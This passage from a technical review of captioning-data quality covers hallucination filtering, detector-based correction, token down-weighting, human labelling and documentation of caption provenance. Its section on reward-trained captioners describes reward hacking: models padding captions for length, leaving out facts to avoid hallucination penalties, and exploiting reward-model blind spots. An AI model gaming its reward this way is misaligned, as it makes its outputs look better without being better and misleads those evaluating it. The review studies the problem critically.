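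Metadata and specialist models can supply facts that the captioner would otherwise have to guess. For images of rendered text, i1's captioner received the wording of the text. This information is about as reliable as such help gets, because the dataset's makers had rendered the text themselves. A species label from a classifier is less certain, and if it is wrong, the captioner may repeat it as fact.

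### Correcting captions before training

A captioner often hallucinates things that are likely from the text alone, so one way to find doubtful sentences is to hide the image. Xing, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleCap*, calculate the probability of each word $c_t$ in a finished caption with and without the image:

$$\Delta p_t = P(c_t \mid \text{image}, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}) - P(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

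One method scores each content word in a caption by how much the image raises the word's probability, and keeps a sentence if its highest-scoring content word is above a threshold. If the image raises the probability of "kettle" from 0.05 to 0.60, the score is 0.55, and the word probably describes something visible. If "sink" goes from 0.80 to 0.85 in a kitchen caption, the score is only 0.05, and the captioner may have predicted the word because kitchens usually have sinks.

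This rule can pass a false sentence if a single word in it is well supported. For example, "a kettle stands beside the sink" would pass because of the kettle even if there were no sink. The rule could also reject a true sentence about a real sink if the sentence is predictable.

After filtering, 25.8% of Qwen2-VL's captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image, down from 44.2%. But the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell only from 7.5% to 6.8%. The filter removes whole sentences, so much of the first drop probably comes from captions mentioning fewer objects.

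ScaleCap then adds detail back. A language model turns the surviving sentences into requests such as "Describe more details about the airplane", a vision-language model answers them, and the same filter checks the answers. Finally, the language model merges everything into one caption.

Xing and colleagues captioned 450,000 images with ScaleCap and used them in an extra training stage for three vision-language models. One model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 64.7 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 61.6 without the extra stage and 62.4 with ShareGPT4V's captions. It averaged 63.0 with captions from DenseFusion, a dataset built with specialist models for detecting objects, tagging and reading text. The ranking was the same for the other two models. The gain can't all be attributed to fewer errors, because ScaleCap's captions were also much longer and its team had selected most of the images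 separately.

The method requires a lot of computation. A caption can need 20 or more follow-up requests, and merging the answers can involve 20,000 tokens of text. When a 7-billion-parameter language model replaced the 72-billion-parameter one, the average score on questions answered using only the captions fell from 58.5 to 46.5. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter can't detect biased or offensive content.

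*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses object detectors instead. GPT-4o lists the objects in a caption and suggests others that often occur with them, such as a lamp near a table and chair. Three detectors then look for all of these in the full-size image. If none of them finds an object from the original caption, GPT-4o removes that object from the text. If they find a suggested object with enough confidence, the captioner describes that part of the image and GPT-4o adds the description to the caption.

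The team tested this on 266 crowded high-resolution photographs by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about the objects in them, using only the captions. The paper reports relative gains of up to 50%, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points and stayed between 50% and 52%, close to what guessing would achieve. The captions still mentioned too few objects to answer most of the questions.

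Correction can also introduce errors. In one of the team's examples, the original caption called a blue race car a vintage model, and the corrected caption called it a Fiat Abarth 1300 GT, but it was a Fiat 124 Coupe. A detector that confirms there is a car can't check which model it is. The rule for removing objects can also delete the correct name of a rare object if none of the detectors recognizes it. Lee and colleagues did not train a student model on the corrected captions, so the effect of the corrections on a student is unknown.

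### Giving doubtful words less weight

Yu and colleagues leave the captions unchanged and reduce the influence of doubtful words during training. They calculate three scores for each token: its probability given the image and the earlier text, its probability given the earlier text alone, and the difference between them. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated words in 1,000 captions. The scores of these words differed somewhat from those of other words, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

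In an image generator, cross-attention determines how much each caption token influences each part of the picture. The method uses the text-only score to reduce the cross-attention weight of tokens that are too predictable without the image. The draft's formula gives these tokens a negative weight, which doesn't match its description. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 200 test prompts in each category.

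| Training captions | Position | Colour | Number | Features | Average | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-Captioner | 31% | 53% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% | 27.13 |
| Share-Captioner, weighted | 33% | 55% | 20% | 64% | 43.0% | 24.63 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 30% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% | 27.25 |
| LLaVA 1.6, weighted | 27% | 56% | 12% | 66% | 40.3% | 31.50 |

Both averages rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance with 800 prompts. With LLaVA's captions, large gains in colour and features hid losses in position, number and image quality. Giving less weight to a predictable word removes useful information when the word is true.

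The method's results also depend heavily on its threshold. The best of five settings averaged 43.0%, and the other four averaged between 33.3% and 40.0%. The draft is inconsistent about which captioner these runs used, but whichever it was, at least three of the five settings did worse than no weighting. Weighting needs only one extra pass through a vision-language model, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

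### Human labels and frozen models

Filtering a teacher model's labels can't add an ability the teacher lacks, which is why PerceptionLM used human labels for hard video tasks. An audit can show where human labelling is most needed. Counts and directions are good candidates, because automatic detectors often missed errors in them on HalDec-Bench.

Describing 10,000 images aloud would take about 400 hours at the speed measured for Localized Narratives. The human labels would be a tiny share of a large dataset, so they need to be sampled more often in training than their share of the data, as the true labels were in the CIFAR-10 experiments on confirmation bias.

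In repeated training loops, using a frozen captioner to relabel the generator's pictures slowed the decline in their quality. Keeping this captioner takes almost no resources, but its errors persist, so a developer still has to audit it.

### Captioners trained with rewards

Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to improve captioners. The captioner writes captions, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. This reduces the need for expensive example captions, but the captioner learns to write whatever the reward function scores highly.

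*CapRL* (2025) defines a good caption by its usefulness. A language model that can't view the image answers multiple-choice questions about it from the caption alone, and the reward is the share it gets right:

$$R(c) = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly from } c}{\text{all questions}}$$

A 3-billion-parameter captioner trained this way captioned 5 million images, and training on those captions improved results across 12 benchmarks. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video and reports that compact captioners match some much larger models in tests of detailed description.

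This reward does not rely on a model to rate the caption, but the choice of questions biases it. Naming a bird's species adds nothing to the reward if no question covers it, and an invented detail lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. A longer caption is likely to answer more questions, so the reward also favours length. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly verbose descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning, and proposes a reward that combines completeness with correctness.

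A reward based on a model's overall judgement can lead a captioner to leave out facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tracked hallucinations and missing facts during training. With a single overall score as the reward, hallucinations fell quickly but missing facts rose substantially, especially when the judge had no reference caption for comparison. The captioner hallucinated less partly because it described less. Rewards based on differences between individual claims gave more control. One version kept missing facts low, while another steadily reduced hallucinations without adding many missing facts.

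Other rewards have the weaknesses of the models that compute them. *Re³Cap* (2026) compares its method with several of these rewards, including the CLIP score and the similarity between the original image and images retrieved with the caption. In *VCap* (2026), a frozen model checks the caption against the image and gives it up to ten points each for correctness, completeness and text quality. If that model can't count, its scores give the captioner no useful signal about counting.

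The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, which learn to give longer answers because these earn higher rewards even when they are no more accurate. Training against a reward model favours the errors that the reward model misses. The reward model's score will therefore rise whether or not the captions improve, so the final audit needs people or an unrelated model.

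### What the documentation should record

Later users can repeat these checks only if the dataset's makers document how they produced the captions. The table compares the information these users need with what Zeng and colleagues disclose about i1, one of the most open recent releases.

| What to record | Disclosed for i1 |
|---|---|
| Captioner and version | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, run at 8-bit precision |
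| Prompt | Full wording, including separate prompts for the two text-rendering datasets |
| Images as captioned | Cropped to a square and reduced to 512 by 512 pixels if larger |
| Sampling settings | Data-processing code released |
| Filters | Minimum image sizes for each stage of high-resolution training |
| Original text | Almost none used; one dataset's ready-made captions kept as one of five sets |
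| Known failures | Caption lengths, but no caption error rate in the sections on data |

A detailed record of how the captions were made lets another team produce very similar ones or run a swap test with a different captioner. The record should give the captioner's exact version, because two models with nearly the same name can make different mistakes. It should also give the sampling settings, including the random seed if there is one. Keeping the original text beside the new caption takes little storage and lets researchers search for names that the new caption left out, even if the student model never trains on the original text.

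Zeng and colleagues also checked whether test prompts had leaked into i1's training captions. Half the prompts in PRISM-Bench came from the dataset whose ready-made captions they used, though the dataset's makers had removed those examples from it. Zeng's team searched for exact matches and found none, but this search would not catch a reworded prompt.

The main missing figure is the error rate of i1's captions. Checking 1,000 of them would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. Checking the species names in a few hundred more would show whether a generator could safely learn bird species from the captions.
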